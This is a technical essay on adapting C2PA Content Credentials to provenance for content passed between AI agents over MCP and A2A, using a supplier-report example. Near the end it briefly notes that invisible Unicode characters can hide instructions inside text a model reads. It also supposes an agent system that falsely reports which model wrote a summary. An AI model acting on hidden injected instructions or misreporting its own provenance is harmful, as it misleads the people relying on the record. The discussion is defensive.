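# C2PA Content Credentials as a Model for Provenance Between AI Agents

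## What Content Credentials record and what agents send one another

Content Credentials are signed records of where a media file came from and how people and software changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body under the Linux Foundation, publishes the specification, and cameras, image editors and generative AI tools can attach the credentials to the files they produce. AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the next step and calls other software to carry it out) also pass content such as query results, documents, summaries and orders along chains. The final recipient may want to know where the content came from and what happened to it along the way. Content Credentials are an obvious candidate for providing this information, but C2PA designed them for media, and much of what agents exchange is very different from media files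 such as photographs.

### Provenance and the cryptography behind it

Provenance is the history of a piece of content: who or what made it, from what earlier material, and with what changes. *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (Parsons and Rosenthol, 2024) defines it for web engineers as the basic trustworthy facts about the origins of digital content.

A false statement with a correct signature passes every check. A genuine, unaltered photograph may show a staged scene, and a price database can sign a figure that went out of date last month. C2PA accepts this limit in its guiding principles, restated in version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026). Under these principles, the standard should establish only that the statements belong to the asset, have the correct form and are free from tampering, without judging whether provenance data is good or bad.

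Content Credentials use hashes, digital signatures and certificates, all much older than C2PA. C2PA (2025) describes preferring existing standards as a design goal, since systems that already support those standards can adopt the new one more easily.

A hash function computes a short, fixed-length number, called a hash, from a string of bytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share a hash. Anyone who has the original hash can later check whether the bytes are still the same. The check doesn't show what changed or whether the change mattered, so a photograph resaved at a slightly different compression fails it just as a forged one does.

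A digital signature relies on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Software computes the signature from the data and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data.

A public key doesn't identify its holder, so a certificate authority signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a named holder. The authority's own key may have a certificate from a higher authority, so the checking software follows the chain until it reaches an authority it already accepts. Web browsers do this whenever they open a secure page, and Content Credentials use the same certificate format, X.509.

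### Who made the standard, and its versions

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, according to Dublin Core, a metadata organisation. C2PA writes the specification, while the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe started with The New York Times and Twitter in November 2019, promotes adoption. In its introduction to the specification, C2PA says the work is needed because misattributed content spreads quickly on social platforms, and because people who want to attach information about their own work lacked a secure, tamper-evident way to do so across platforms. Participation is voluntary, so the system helps people who want to show where their content came from but does little about those who prefer to hide it.

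C2PA released version 1.0 in December 2021. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, removed the fields that identified people, allowed only X.509 certificates for signing, and introduced the C2PA Trust List, a default list of authorities that issue certificates to hardware and software. A signature that relies on this list identifies a camera or a program, not the journalist who used it. This happens to suit AI agents, which are also software.

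Since version 2.1, released in September 2024, a program that records an ingredient must also validate the ingredient's own credentials. An ingredient is an earlier asset that went into the current one, such as a photograph on a page. Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, with a companion specification for finding manifests that have become separated from their files.

The version history dates version 2.3 to December 2025, the document itself is dated 5 January 2026, and C2PA (2026) announced the release on 9 February. Version 2.3 added methods for live video and plain text, both of which are closer to an agent's output than a photograph is. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), dated 8 July, lists 2.4 as the current version, so 2.4 must have come out between February and July 2026. No later version appears to exist as of early October.

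### A photograph on its way to a reader

In C2PA's introductory example, a photographer takes a picture and the camera creates a manifest, the signed record at the centre of the system. The manifest contains statements about the camera and its location, a thumbnail, and a hash that binds the manifest to the photograph. The camera lists these items in a structure called a claim, signs the claim, and embeds the manifest in the JPEG file.

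Suppose a picture editor then crops the file in a program that supports C2PA. The crop changes the bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches the file. The program keeps the camera's manifest as history and adds and signs a new one, which records the crop, names the original photograph as an ingredient and contains a hash of the cropped file. C2PA calls this newest record the active manifest. A validator (the checking software) compares the file with the hash in this manifest rather than the camera's.

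A newspaper publishes the cropped file, and a reader uploads it to a verification site. In C2PA's terms, a "valid" result means that neither the credential nor the content has changed since signing. A "trusted" result means that the file is valid and the signer is on the C2PA Trust List. The site may also find no Content Credentials, either because the file never had any or because a program that handled it dropped them.

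News organisations are still working to make this routine. Agence France-Presse ran a proof of concept in its photo department during the 2024 US presidential election, and an equivalent trial for video is due to finish in the first quarter of 2027, according to TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity*.

The camera signs the photograph after the exposure, and the editing program signs it when the editor saves. Both sign when the file has stopped changing.

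### How an agent calls a tool

Agents commonly pass content in structured messages, many of which follow one of two open protocols. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools or read data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) to delegate work to other agents. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the same program often uses both, because an agent that accepts a job over A2A will call tools over MCP to complete it.

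The current revision of MCP bears the date 28 July 2026. In the form that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) documents, an agent's software sends a request with the name of a tool and its arguments. The format is JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. A request for the price of a casting could look like this, without the version information that every request must also carry:

```json
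{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_price",
    "arguments": { "supplier": "S-118", "part": "C-40" }
  }
}
```

The server that runs the tool replies with a result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "{\"unitPrice\": 4.12, \"currency\": \"EUR\"}" }
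    ],
    "structuredContent": { "unitPrice": 4.12, "currency": "EUR" }
  }
}
```

The answer appears twice, once as structured data and once as text. The protocol recommends this so that older clients can still read the result. A result may also contain an image or sound recording, encoded as text inside the message, or a link to a file that the client can fetch. Each item can carry annotations for its intended audience, priority and time of last modification. None of these records who produced the content.

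The July revision also made MCP stateless. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and the opening handshake, so each request is now self-contained. A server that needs to connect one call with the next returns an identifier, which the model must repeat in the later call. This suggests that the protocol keeps no history of a chain of calls, so any link between an order and the price lookup behind it must come from the agent or the tools.

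### How an agent hands work to another agent

Google published A2A in April 2025. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP.

In the terms of the A2A specification, a message is one communication turn between a client and a remote agent, and it consists of parts. A part can hold text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. A request to summarise a PDF might read as follows, with the file encoded as text and cut short here:

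```json
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-204",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "Summarise this audit in 300 words." },
      { "raw": "JVBERi0xLjcK...", "mediaType": "application/pdf" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The remote agent can answer at once with a message of its own. For longer work it opens a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state such as "working" or "completed". What the task produces is an artifact, which again consists of parts. If the client asked for streaming, the remote agent sends the task first and then a series of updates, until the task reaches a final state and the stream closes. Two items from such a stream, the task and the first piece of an artifact:

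```json
{ "task": { "id": "task-31", "contextId": "ctx-8",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING" } } }

{ "artifactUpdate": { "taskId": "task-31", "contextId": "ctx-8",
    "artifact": { "artifactId": "a-1", "name": "summary",
      "parts": [ { "text": "The auditor visited the plant in May and" } ] } } }
```

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client receives the agent's advertised skills, the task's identifier and the states the task passes through, but nothing about the agent's tools, memory or internal plan. A company can therefore see that a partner's agent completed a summary, but not what the agent read to write it. A provenance record might supply some of this information, though only what the partner is willing to disclose.

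### The supplier report

An ordinary business task can combine these forms. For example, an agent at company A takes five steps to prepare a report on a supplier and then place an order. How closely each output resembles a file is a judgement based on the message formats, and C2PA has not published such a classification.

| Step | What passes | Resemblance to a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent calls a price-database tool | A small JSON result, made for this one call | Weak |
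| 2. It fetches a signed photograph of the factory from the web | A JPEG with a manifest inside | It is a file |
| 3. An agent at company B summarises a 40-page PDF | The PDF goes out, and text comes back in pieces | The PDF is a file; the summary becomes one only if somebody saves it |
| 4. The agent assembles the report | A PDF with text, figures and the photograph | It is a file |
| 5. It calls a tool that places an order | A request with a part number and a quantity, then a confirmation | Weak |

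Steps 2 and 4 are close to the work C2PA wrote the standard for. The photograph has the same kind of history as any press picture. The finished PDF is what C2PA calls a composed asset, which a program builds from parts of other assets, and a program can embed a manifest in a PDF.

The message giving the price in step 1 is written only in response to a question. The database holds no master copy of it, and the same question an hour later may bring a different price. In step 3, company A's agent can start reading, and even acting, before company B's agent has finished writing. In step 5, company A's agent is the sender. The origin of its request matters most there, and the operator of the ordering tool is the one with a reason to check it. The request's effect, a delivery of castings and an invoice, also matters more than its text.

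Agent traffic can still fall within the standard's definitions. C2PA defines an asset as a file or stream of data that contains digital content, asset metadata and, optionally, a manifest. A glossary note extends "file" to include cloud-native and dynamically generated data. Under that wording, the price result, the streamed summary and the text of the order are all assets. Placing the order is an event, not an asset, although a manifest could perhaps describe it in one of its statements.

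The technical provisions are narrower than the definition. The references in version 2.3 list image, audio, video, font and document formats as embeddable, but they list JSON among the core formats that the specification itself uses. A program can partly work around this limit because C2PA also allows manifests outside the asset and has a method for unstructured text. Even so, a JPEG has a definite end, a place inside for the record, and a reader who opens it only when the work is done. A tool result or a half-finished summary may lack these. Which parts of the C2PA model depend on the content being a finished file?

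## The signed manifest and what it would say about an agent's output

Little in a manifest depends on the content being a file. One required hash ties the manifest to the content's bytes, and the rest is mostly a signed set of labelled statements. A program could write such statements about a summary or a price as easily as about a photograph. Their usefulness to the recipient depends on what the program states and who vouches for each statement.

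### How a program makes a manifest

The claim generator, the camera or program that makes and signs the record, starts by collecting assertions. An assertion is a labelled piece of data about the asset, such as the camera's maker, an edit, a thumbnail or a hash of the content. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), labels defined by the standard begin with `c2pa`, and all others begin with an internet domain, as in `com.litware`. A label can also include a version number (`c2pa.actions.v2`) and, when a manifest has several assertions of one kind, a counter (`c2pa.metadata__1`).

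The program then hashes each assertion, label included, and writes the claim. The claim lists every assertion by its address inside the record and its hash, along with the name of the claim generator and an identifier for this version of the asset. With assertions a1 to an at addresses u1 to un, a hash function H and a private key k, the essential part is:

```text
claim     = ( generator, (u1, H(a1)), ..., (un, H(an)) )
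signature = Sign(k, claim)
```

The program signs only the claim, but the signature also protects the assertions because the claim contains a hash of each one. If someone alters an assertion, it no longer matches its hash, and changing the hash to match would invalidate the signature.

After signing, the program should, if possible, get a time-stamp from an outside authority to confirm when the signature existed. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid once the signing certificate expires or its issuer revokes it. A company that keeps supplier reports for years would need this step, which adds a network request to each signing.

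The assertions, the claim and the signature together form the manifest. It goes into the manifest store, which also contains the manifests of any ingredients and always has the active manifest last. The program embeds the store in the file or puts it in an external manifest repository.

The manifest uses three formats. The claim and most of the standard assertions use CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a compact binary format similar to JSON. The claim must follow CBOR's rules for deterministic encoding, so that the same data always gives the same bytes. The signature uses COSE (CBOR Object Signing and Encryption), which packages the signature value with the name of the algorithm and the signer's certificates. The container format, JUMBF (JPEG Universal Metadata Box Format), puts each element in a labelled box with an address. A box can hold CBOR, JSON, an image or other data. C2PA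 considered using CBOR for the whole record but decided against it because CBOR is not a container format.

Embedding takes extra work in formats such as JPEG, where the store comes before the image data and its length shifts everything after it. The program doesn't know that length until it has signed, so it first embeds a temporary claim with empty padding, then fills in the real hash and signature. C2PA recommends 25 kilobytes of initial padding for the signature alone, while company B's 300-word summary is about two kilobytes. An external store needs no such padding, and one of C2PA's stated reasons for using one is that the store may be larger than the content.

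Signing also takes time. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends making manifests as rarely as possible, at significant events such as the creation of an asset or an export from an editing program. In the supplier example, the finished summary and the assembled PDF seem to qualify, but the status updates in between do not.

### Whose statement an assertion is

The claim sorts its assertions into two lists, "created" and "gathered". C2PA attributes created assertions to the signer, but not gathered ones, which the claim generator received from a person or another component of the workflow. The claim includes a hash of every assertion, so later changes can be detected. For a gathered assertion, though, the signature establishes only that the data was in the record at signing.

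The same rule applies to information inside the content. The content hash may cover a GPS position in a photograph's ordinary metadata, but the signer is responsible for its accuracy only after copying it into a created assertion. By analogy, if company B's summary ended with "written by model L", tampering with that line would be detectable, but the line would not be a statement by the signer.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains that the initiative's software kit, by default, labels only the hard binding as "created", meaning that the signer vouches for it. Every other assertion is labeled "gathered" unless the developer changes the settings. An agent developer could easily leave those settings alone and produce a record in which the signer vouches for the hash of the text but not for the model, the inputs or even the fact that a machine wrote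 it.

Unlike a camera, a model can make statements about its own work, and these have to be sorted into created or gathered assertions. Company B's program sent the request to the model, so it can put the model's name in a created assertion. But it can't confirm a remark by the model such as "I read all 40 pages", and C2PA's definitions suggest that such remarks belong with the gathered assertions.

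### Actions, source types and custom labels

Every standard manifest must contain an actions assertion whose first entry must be `c2pa.created` or `c2pa.opened`. A program records `c2pa.created` for new content and `c2pa.opened` for existing content that it is about to change, with a pointer to the original as an ingredient. Edits such as `c2pa.cropped` follow. Company B's agent writes a new text, so `c2pa.created` fits even though the text draws on a PDF.

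If the new asset has content, C2PA's guidance also requires a digital source type. According to *c2pa 0.79.5*, the documentation of a programming library for Content Credentials, the type must come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) list or from C2PA's own additions. The IPTC term for AI output is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, which refers to media that an algorithm created using a model derived from sampled content. `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` covers a mixture of AI-generated and other elements. It would suit company A's report, which combines a camera photograph with text from a model.

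The price result in step 1 fits this vocabulary poorly. The term `dataDrivenMedia` means a representation of data through human programming or creativity, which is closer to a chart than to a database row. C2PA's own `trainedAlgorithmicData` seems to be for data that a model produced, and an ordinary price lookup involves no model.

An actions assertion can also use the `allActionsIncluded` field to state whether its list of actions is complete. Version 2.3 of the specification recommends that programs set it. A stricter comment in Google's *actions assertion.proto*, a schema file for software that reads and writes these records, requires conformant records to give the field a value. For an agent, "true" would be a strong promise that no unlisted step came between the model's output and the delivered text.

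Organisations can define their own assertions, containing any data, for anything the standard lacks. A validator can check the hash of a custom assertion without knowing what the data means, but company A's software could use company B's custom fields only if both companies had agreed on the labels and their meaning. A published agreement, here called an agent profile, would spare each pair of companies from negotiating its own. C2PA's guidance also describes encrypted assertions, which only someone with the key can read. Company B could use one to tell company A about its model without telling every later recipient.

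One shared assertion, `cawg.training-mining`, is already relevant to agents. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) maintains it as the replacement for an assertion that C2PA dropped. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation, the assertion's `cawg.ai_inference` entry specifies whether a trained model may take the asset as input to infer a result. If the factory photograph's entry were set to `notAllowed`, company A's agent could still put the photograph in the report but would have reason not to give it to a model as input.

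### A manifest for company B's summary

This is a shortened, fictional manifest for step 3. An agent profile would have to define the lines marked NEW, and everything else uses structures from the C2PA specification.

```text
{
  "manifest": "urn:c2pa:1c9f6a52-7d3e-4b8a-9c41-5e0d2f7a8b36:company-b",

  "claim": {
    "instanceID": "summary-a-1",
    "alg": "sha256",
    "claim_generator_info": { "name": "B Summary Agent", "version": "4.2" },
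    "signature": "-> claim_signature",
    "created_assertions": [
      { "url": "c2pa.hash.data",            "hash": "9f2a..." },
      { "url": "c2pa.actions.v2",           "hash": "41c7..." },
      { "url": "c2pa.ingredient.v3",        "hash": "e05b..." },
      { "url": "c2pa.ingredient.v3__1",     "hash": "77d1..." },
      { "url": "c2pa.ingredient.v3__2",     "hash": "0ac4..." },
      { "url": "com.company-b.agent-task",  "hash": "b83e..." }   // NEW
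    ],
    "gathered_assertions": [
      { "url": "c2pa.embedded-data",        "hash": "5d90..." },
      { "url": "com.company-b.model-note",  "hash": "c216..." }   // NEW
    ]
  },

  "assertions": {
    "c2pa.hash.data": { "hash": "<hash of the summary's bytes>" },
    "c2pa.actions.v2": {
      "actions": [ {
        "action": "c2pa.created",
        "digitalSourceType": ".../trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
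        "softwareAgent": { "name": "B Summary Agent" }
      } ],
      "allActionsIncluded": true
    },
    "c2pa.ingredient.v3":    { "dc:title": "audit.pdf", "relationship": "inputTo" },
    "c2pa.ingredient.v3__1": { "dc:title": "prompt", "relationship": "inputTo",
                               "data": "-> c2pa.embedded-data" },
    "c2pa.ingredient.v3__2": { "dc:title": "model", "relationship": "inputTo",
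                               "dataTypes": [ { "type": "c2pa.types.generator" } ],
                               "description": "Hosted language model L" },
    "c2pa.embedded-data": "Summarise this audit in 300 words.",
    "com.company-b.agent-task": {                                 // NEW
      "modelVersion": "L-2026-08-14",                             // NEW
      "taskId": "task-31",                                        // NEW
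      "actedFor": "Company A"                                     // NEW
    },
    "com.company-b.model-note": "Annex C was unreadable."         // NEW
  },

  "claim_signature": { "alg": "ES256", "certificates": "...",
                       "timeStamp": "...", "value": "..." }
}
```

The manifest already has a place for much of what company A would want to know. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines the relationship `inputTo` for material that went into a computational process such as an AI model, and gives a prompt and a model as examples. The field `softwareAgent` names the software that performed an action, and is older than the current use of "agent".

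The model's version is a partial exception. For a model that anyone can download, the ingredient can contain a web address and a hash, which identify the exact file. For a private model, C2PA offers a type, a free-text description and a link to an information page. C2PA's examples include a version number, but they attach it to the type (a TensorFlow model, version 1.5.0), so it seems to describe the format and not the model. Company B could write the version into the description, but software that compares versions needs a field with a fixed meaning.

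The task identifier would link the manifest to the A2A task under which company A ordered the work. Without it, no one could tell from the record whether the summary was made for this order or an earlier one for the same PDF.

In this example "acted for" means the customer, and company B can write any customer's name there without asking. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* might provide firmer evidence, because it lets a named actor document its relationship to an asset made by the actor or on its behalf, independently of the claim generator. Company A would presumably have to take part while company B was making the record, which is more than a customer normally does before delivery.

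An agent could send the manifest as a second part of the A2A artifact, next to the text, with the media type `application/c2pa` that C2PA assigns to manifest stores. Neither A2A nor C2PA prescribes this arrangement.

### Why the model's name is still company B's word

Suppose company B's servers are busy and the system sends the job to a cheaper model, but the software still writes the usual version into `modelVersion`. Company A's validator would still report a valid manifest, because none of its checks involve the model. A hash of the model file would not help, because it identifies the file without showing that company B ran it.

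This is consistent with C2PA's trust model, which covers only the signer's identity. The recipient uses that identity, together with other signals, to decide whether the assertions are true. A signed receipt from the model's provider would add a second source, but company A would then have to trust the provider, and somebody would have to link the receipt to this text.

The signature still prevents anyone between the two companies from changing the version unnoticed, and it makes it hard for company B to deny having made the statement. If company A later learned from an invoice or a log that a different model had done the work, it would have the signed false statement as evidence.

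### Removing and adding statements later

Company A may not want every reader of its report to see the instruction it gave company B. Data embedded in a manifest passes into every later manifest that includes the asset as an ingredient, but C2PA lets a program redact the assertion holding that data when it adds the ingredient. The program either deletes the assertion or keeps its labelled box and replaces the contents with a fixed marker and zeros. It must then list the assertion's address in the `redacted_assertions` field of its own claim, and C2PA strongly recommends recording a `c2pa.redacted` action as well.

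Removing the `c2pa.embedded-data` assertion leaves Company B's claim unchanged, so its signature still verifies. The claim still lists the assertion's label and hash, so a later reader can tell that someone removed it, and software can apply a rule about whether that is acceptable.

The remaining hash may reveal information, because anyone could hash likely prompts or company names and look for a match. Short fields would be the easiest to guess. C2PA lets programs add a salt of 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion's box before hashing, which would make guessing infeasible for anyone without the salt. Because the salt is in the labelled part of the box, it apparently disappears only when the program deletes the whole assertion. This advice isn't in C2PA's redaction rules but follows from how the format works.

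C2PA forbids redacting actions, because they are essential to understanding an asset's history, and hard bindings, because a validator needs them to check integrity. A program may redact an ingredient assertion, but it must also remove the ingredient's own manifest if nothing else refers to it. The redaction rules don't require the original signer's consent.

All the NEW fields in the sample can therefore be removed. Company A, or any company that later reuses the summary, could delete `com.company-b.agent-task` and leave only its label. An agent profile could protect the model version and task identifier by moving them into the parameters of the `c2pa.created` action, which accept any data and cannot be redacted. The prompt is more likely to be confidential, so it would be better kept in its own assertion, where it can be redacted.

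When a program changes the record but not the content, it writes an update manifest. The update manifest has no hard binding or thumbnail, and its single ingredient is the previous manifest. Its actions assertion can contain only `c2pa.edited.metadata`, `c2pa.opened`, `c2pa.published` and `c2pa.redacted`. Company A's agent could use an update manifest to record that a buyer approved the summary before the order went out. The approval would have to go in a custom assertion, because custom actions aren't permitted.

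An agent that only forwards the summary could record the hop in an update manifest. But each update manifest needs its own signature, and C2PA advises signing sparingly, which is a reason not to create one at every hop.

### Digimarc's product and other tools for agents

Digimarc, a watermarking and authentication company, sells an MCP server that applies C2PA to agent workflows. Digimarc (2026) announced the server on 28 May. Software can use it to stamp content and to verify, log, audit and retrieve provenance information. The company describes its seals as "policy-gated", meaning that the service issues one only if the agent's identity, the artifact's integrity and the time of the request meet set criteria. Customers can add a watermark in case processing alters or removes the metadata.

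The product was at an early stage when Digimarc announced it with a small group of build partners. Digimarc wrote on its product page, *Agentic Trust*, that it was still creating the solution. On 16 June Digimarc (2026) listed integrations with agent platforms from ServiceNow, Salesforce, Google and Microsoft. All of them offer stamping, verification before a further action, and retrieval of the full lineage.

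These are the vendor's own descriptions, and the May announcement contains no manifest schema, list of agent-specific fields or test results. The policy gate does address when software should refuse to sign, which C2PA leaves open. It could stop an unknown agent from obtaining a seal for company B's summary, but its three criteria don't include which model wrote the text or whether the summary is accurate.

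Digimarc also says that customers' systems don't need to manage the cryptographic infrastructure. If that means Digimarc's service signs the manifest, the service would get the model's version only from the agent. Under C2PA's definitions, the version would then be a gathered assertion, which the signer does not vouch for.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide to assertions has an example for generative AI tools but none for a chain of agents. A small open-source project, *c2pa-mcp* (2026), gives agents access to existing credentials through MCP. Its "detect" operation quickly reports what a file's credentials contain but doesn't verify them, so an agent that called only "detect" would rely on unchecked data. A separate operation validates the credentials. The project handles JPEG and PNG files, so company A's agent could use it for the factory photograph but not for the price or the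 summary.

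## Hard bindings and the exact bytes of a message

A hard binding, the hash that ties a manifest to its content, is valid only while the bytes stay the same. Photographs and PDFs keep the same bytes in transit unless someone edits or re-saves them, but the bytes of messages between agents often change because the software at each end parses the messages and may serialize them differently.

### Making and checking the hash

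A program can't hash a file together with the manifest inside it, because the manifest has to contain the finished hash. It therefore skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, called an exclusion range, and hashes everything else. For a file of N bytes whose manifest store starts at position s and is L bytes long, the calculation is:

```text
h = H( b[0 .. s-1]  followed by  b[s+L .. N-1] )
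```

In an example from the C2PA specification, the excluded range starts at byte 9,960 and covers 4,213 bytes. The program stores the hash h, the start s and the length L in an assertion. The recipient's validator reads these values, skips the same range, hashes the rest and compares the result with h. The assertion or an enclosing structure must name the hash algorithm, because the standard has no default.

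An attacker can't hide a change by widening the exclusion range to cover it, because the signature protects the assertion that contains the range.

C2PA has several kinds of hard binding, and a standard manifest must contain exactly one of them:

| Content | Assertion | What the program hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Formats without a box structure, and plain text | `c2pa.hash.data` | All bytes outside the listed ranges |
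| JPEG, PNG, GIF and similar formats | `c2pa.hash.boxes` | Sections of the file, listed by name |
| MP4 and related formats | `c2pa.hash.bmff.v3` | Everything except boxes listed by their path |
| A group of files | `c2pa.hash.collection.data` | The files in the group |

A box is a labelled section of a file. Byte ranges work for any format, but C2PA recommends them only where no box-based method is available. For MP4, the program also includes the position of each top-level box in the data it hashes, so a validator can detect if a box has moved. Long videos can use Merkle trees, which let a validator check one piece at a time.

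C2PA's example of a collection is a folder in a training data set. An agent that delivers twenty supplier documents together could use the same method to sign once for all of them.

### The altered GPS location

An exclusion range may also cover ordinary metadata, such as the location a camera writes into a photograph. A photographer can then remove the location before publication without breaking the binding. C2PA permits only the manifest store and asset metadata in these ranges, and it makes the claim generator responsible for ensuring that nothing an attacker puts there can materially affect how people interpret the asset. Its examples of metadata that a program could skip are an unverified user name and the image's rotation.

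Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS location in an exclusion range. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location in a signed photograph from this phone. Proofmode Verify, a validator certified under C2PA's conformance programme, didn't detect the change and displayed the false location. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the wider security study of C2PA that reports this test, argues that a validator should detect a change to any bit of the file.

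The phone and version 2.3 of the specification now include some of the changes the study suggested, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. Version 2.3 recommends that programs include metadata in the hard binding where possible. But if the hash covers the location, removing the location for privacy breaks the binding. The researchers propose handling such removals with additional signatures. With existing C2PA features, a camera can instead put the location only in a created assertion, which a later program can redact without breaking the binding.

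Company A might use the factory photograph's location as evidence that the supplier has a plant at its stated address. An ordinary image library returns the GPS field without indicating whether the hash covers it, so the agent should take the location only from a created assertion.

Agent messages can have the same weakness even if nobody declares an exclusion range. If the hash covers only the text of an MCP result, an intermediary could change the last-modified time in the result's annotations and make an old price look new. Any field that the recipient acts on needs to be in the hashed bytes or in a signed assertion.

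### One price, three hashes

JSON lets a program write the same data in many ways. This short Python program hashes three versions of the price result from step 1:

```python
from hashlib import sha256

versions = [
    b'{"unitPrice":4.12,"currency":"EUR"}',     # 35 bytes
    b'{"currency":"EUR","unitPrice":4.12}',     # other key order, 35 bytes
    b'{"unitPrice": 4.12, "currency": "EUR"}',  # three spaces, 38 bytes
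]
for v in versions:
    print(sha256(v).hexdigest())
```

The code prints three different SHA-256 values, even though any program that reads the JSON gets the same price and currency each time. A manifest bound to the first version would fail validation against the other two.

Such changes can happen unintentionally. A client library usually turns an incoming message into objects in memory, and the agent's code never receives the original bytes. When the agent passes the price on, its library sets the spacing and perhaps the key order. A2A can also use gRPC, a binary transport, and a gateway that converts between gRPC and JSON has to write the data out again. In each case the validator would report a mismatch even though the price had not changed.

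### Canonical JSON or the raw bytes

One remedy is for both sides to convert the data to a single agreed form before hashing. RFC 8785, published in 2020, defines such a form for JSON. A program following it removes whitespace between elements, sorts the keys of every object, writes numbers and strings in one fixed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8. All three versions of the price then become identical to the second line of the example, so they have the same hash. C2PA's deterministic encoding rules for CBOR serve the same purpose for its claims.

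C2PA's data hash has no conversion step, but an agent profile could define the canonical text as the asset. The recipient's software would then produce that text before running the usual check.

Canonical JSON removes only differences in notation. The number 4.12 and the string `"4.12"` still give different hashes, as do a missing field and one set to `null`. RFC 8785 keeps lists in their original order, even where the order doesn't matter. It also leaves the characters in strings unchanged, so an "é" stored as one character won't match an "é" stored as a letter plus an accent, although they look identical.

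Numbers can cause the opposite problem. RFC 8785 treats them as double-precision floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above 9,007,199,254,740,992. Two long order numbers that differ in the last digit could therefore have the same canonical text and hash. Sending long identifiers as strings avoids this.

Duplicate keys are more dangerous. RFC 8785 doesn't allow them, but some JSON parsers accept them and keep the first or the last value. If an order contained two quantities, a validator that accepted duplicates might check one while the ordering tool used the other.

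The alternative is to sign the bytes as first written and send them in a form that libraries don't alter, such as a JSON string. In the MCP result, the `text` item contains the price as a string of 38 characters. A library may rearrange the message around the string, but decoding it always gives the same characters. In A2A, a sender can put the JSON in a `raw` part with the media type `application/json`. This part uses base64, a text encoding for binary data, which makes the data about a third larger.

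The recipient must then read the price from the same bytes that it checked. This is easy to get wrong in MCP because `structuredContent` holds a second copy of the data. Someone could change the price there but not in the text. An agent that verified the text but read the price from `structuredContent` would then use an unverified price.

Raw bytes seem better for tool results because the text copy already exists and needs no new rules about numbers or characters. The arguments of a tool call normally exist only as structured data, so canonical JSON suits them better.

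Neither method distinguishes short messages that have identical bytes. A C2PA hard binding is meant to match one asset and no other, which is realistic for photographs. But the price result contains only a number and a currency. If parts C-40 and C-41 both cost €4.12, their results are identical, and the manifest for C-40 would pass every check if someone attached it to the result for C-41. To prevent this, the database tool needs to record the supplier and part number from the request in the manifest, or repeat them in the result.

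As with redacted assertions, someone could guess a short value from its hash. If a part costs at most €100, there are only 10,000 prices in whole cents, and a computer can hash them all in well under a second. Salting the assertion doesn't help, because the content hash inside it stays the same. Programs can't redact a hard binding either. A manifest for a confidential price therefore shouldn't go into a repository that outsiders can read.

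### Hiding a manifest in plain text

Company B's summary is plain text, with no header or box to hold a manifest. Version 2.3 offers a way to attach the manifest as invisible characters called variation selectors. These exist to specify standardized variants of characters, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23*. There are 256 selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can encode each byte of the manifest as one selector.

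Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts the manifest at the end of the text, after an invisible marker character. The hidden data starts with the label `C2PATXT` and a version number, and includes the manifest's length. The hard binding is an ordinary data hash that excludes this block. Encypher sells provenance services for text and describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification. It says the hidden characters survive copying and pasting, unlike ordinary file metadata.

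The variation selectors take up a lot of space. In UTF-8, 16 of them need three bytes each and the other 240 need four. If the manifest's byte values were evenly spread, each byte would take up about 3.94 bytes on average, so a 10-kilobyte manifest would add roughly 39 kilobytes to a 2-kilobyte summary. The manifest can't be compressed, because C2PA requires a data hash for such text and doesn't allow data hashes with compressed manifests. An agent that gives the whole text to a language model may also pay to process thousands of characters that contribute nothing to the summary.

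Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) object to the method itself in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They accept that the characters are valid but argue that C2PA's use of them breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation sequences. They suggest that the EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated text may have added to the urgency. They also concede that C2PA's recommended placement is unlikely to harm searching or text display, the usual complaints about invisible characters.

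A later proposal, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026), recommends that software show misplaced selectors as missing characters, typically drawn as small boxes. This is a security measure, since attackers can use invisible characters to hide information from a user or slip instructions into the text that a model reads. If display software followed this advice, a 10-kilobyte manifest would appear as about 10,000 boxes after the summary. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the beta revised the text on variation sequences and conformance, but this doesn't establish that the display rule was adopted.

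Agent operators have the same security reason to delete invisible characters from incoming text, and a simple filter would delete the manifest too.

Version 2.4 adds methods for HTML and for structured text. The structured-text method puts a visible block in a comment or in the header lines that some formats allow. The block contains either the manifest or a link to it. The *c2pa-structured-text* library from writerslogic applies this method to source code, configuration files and markup.

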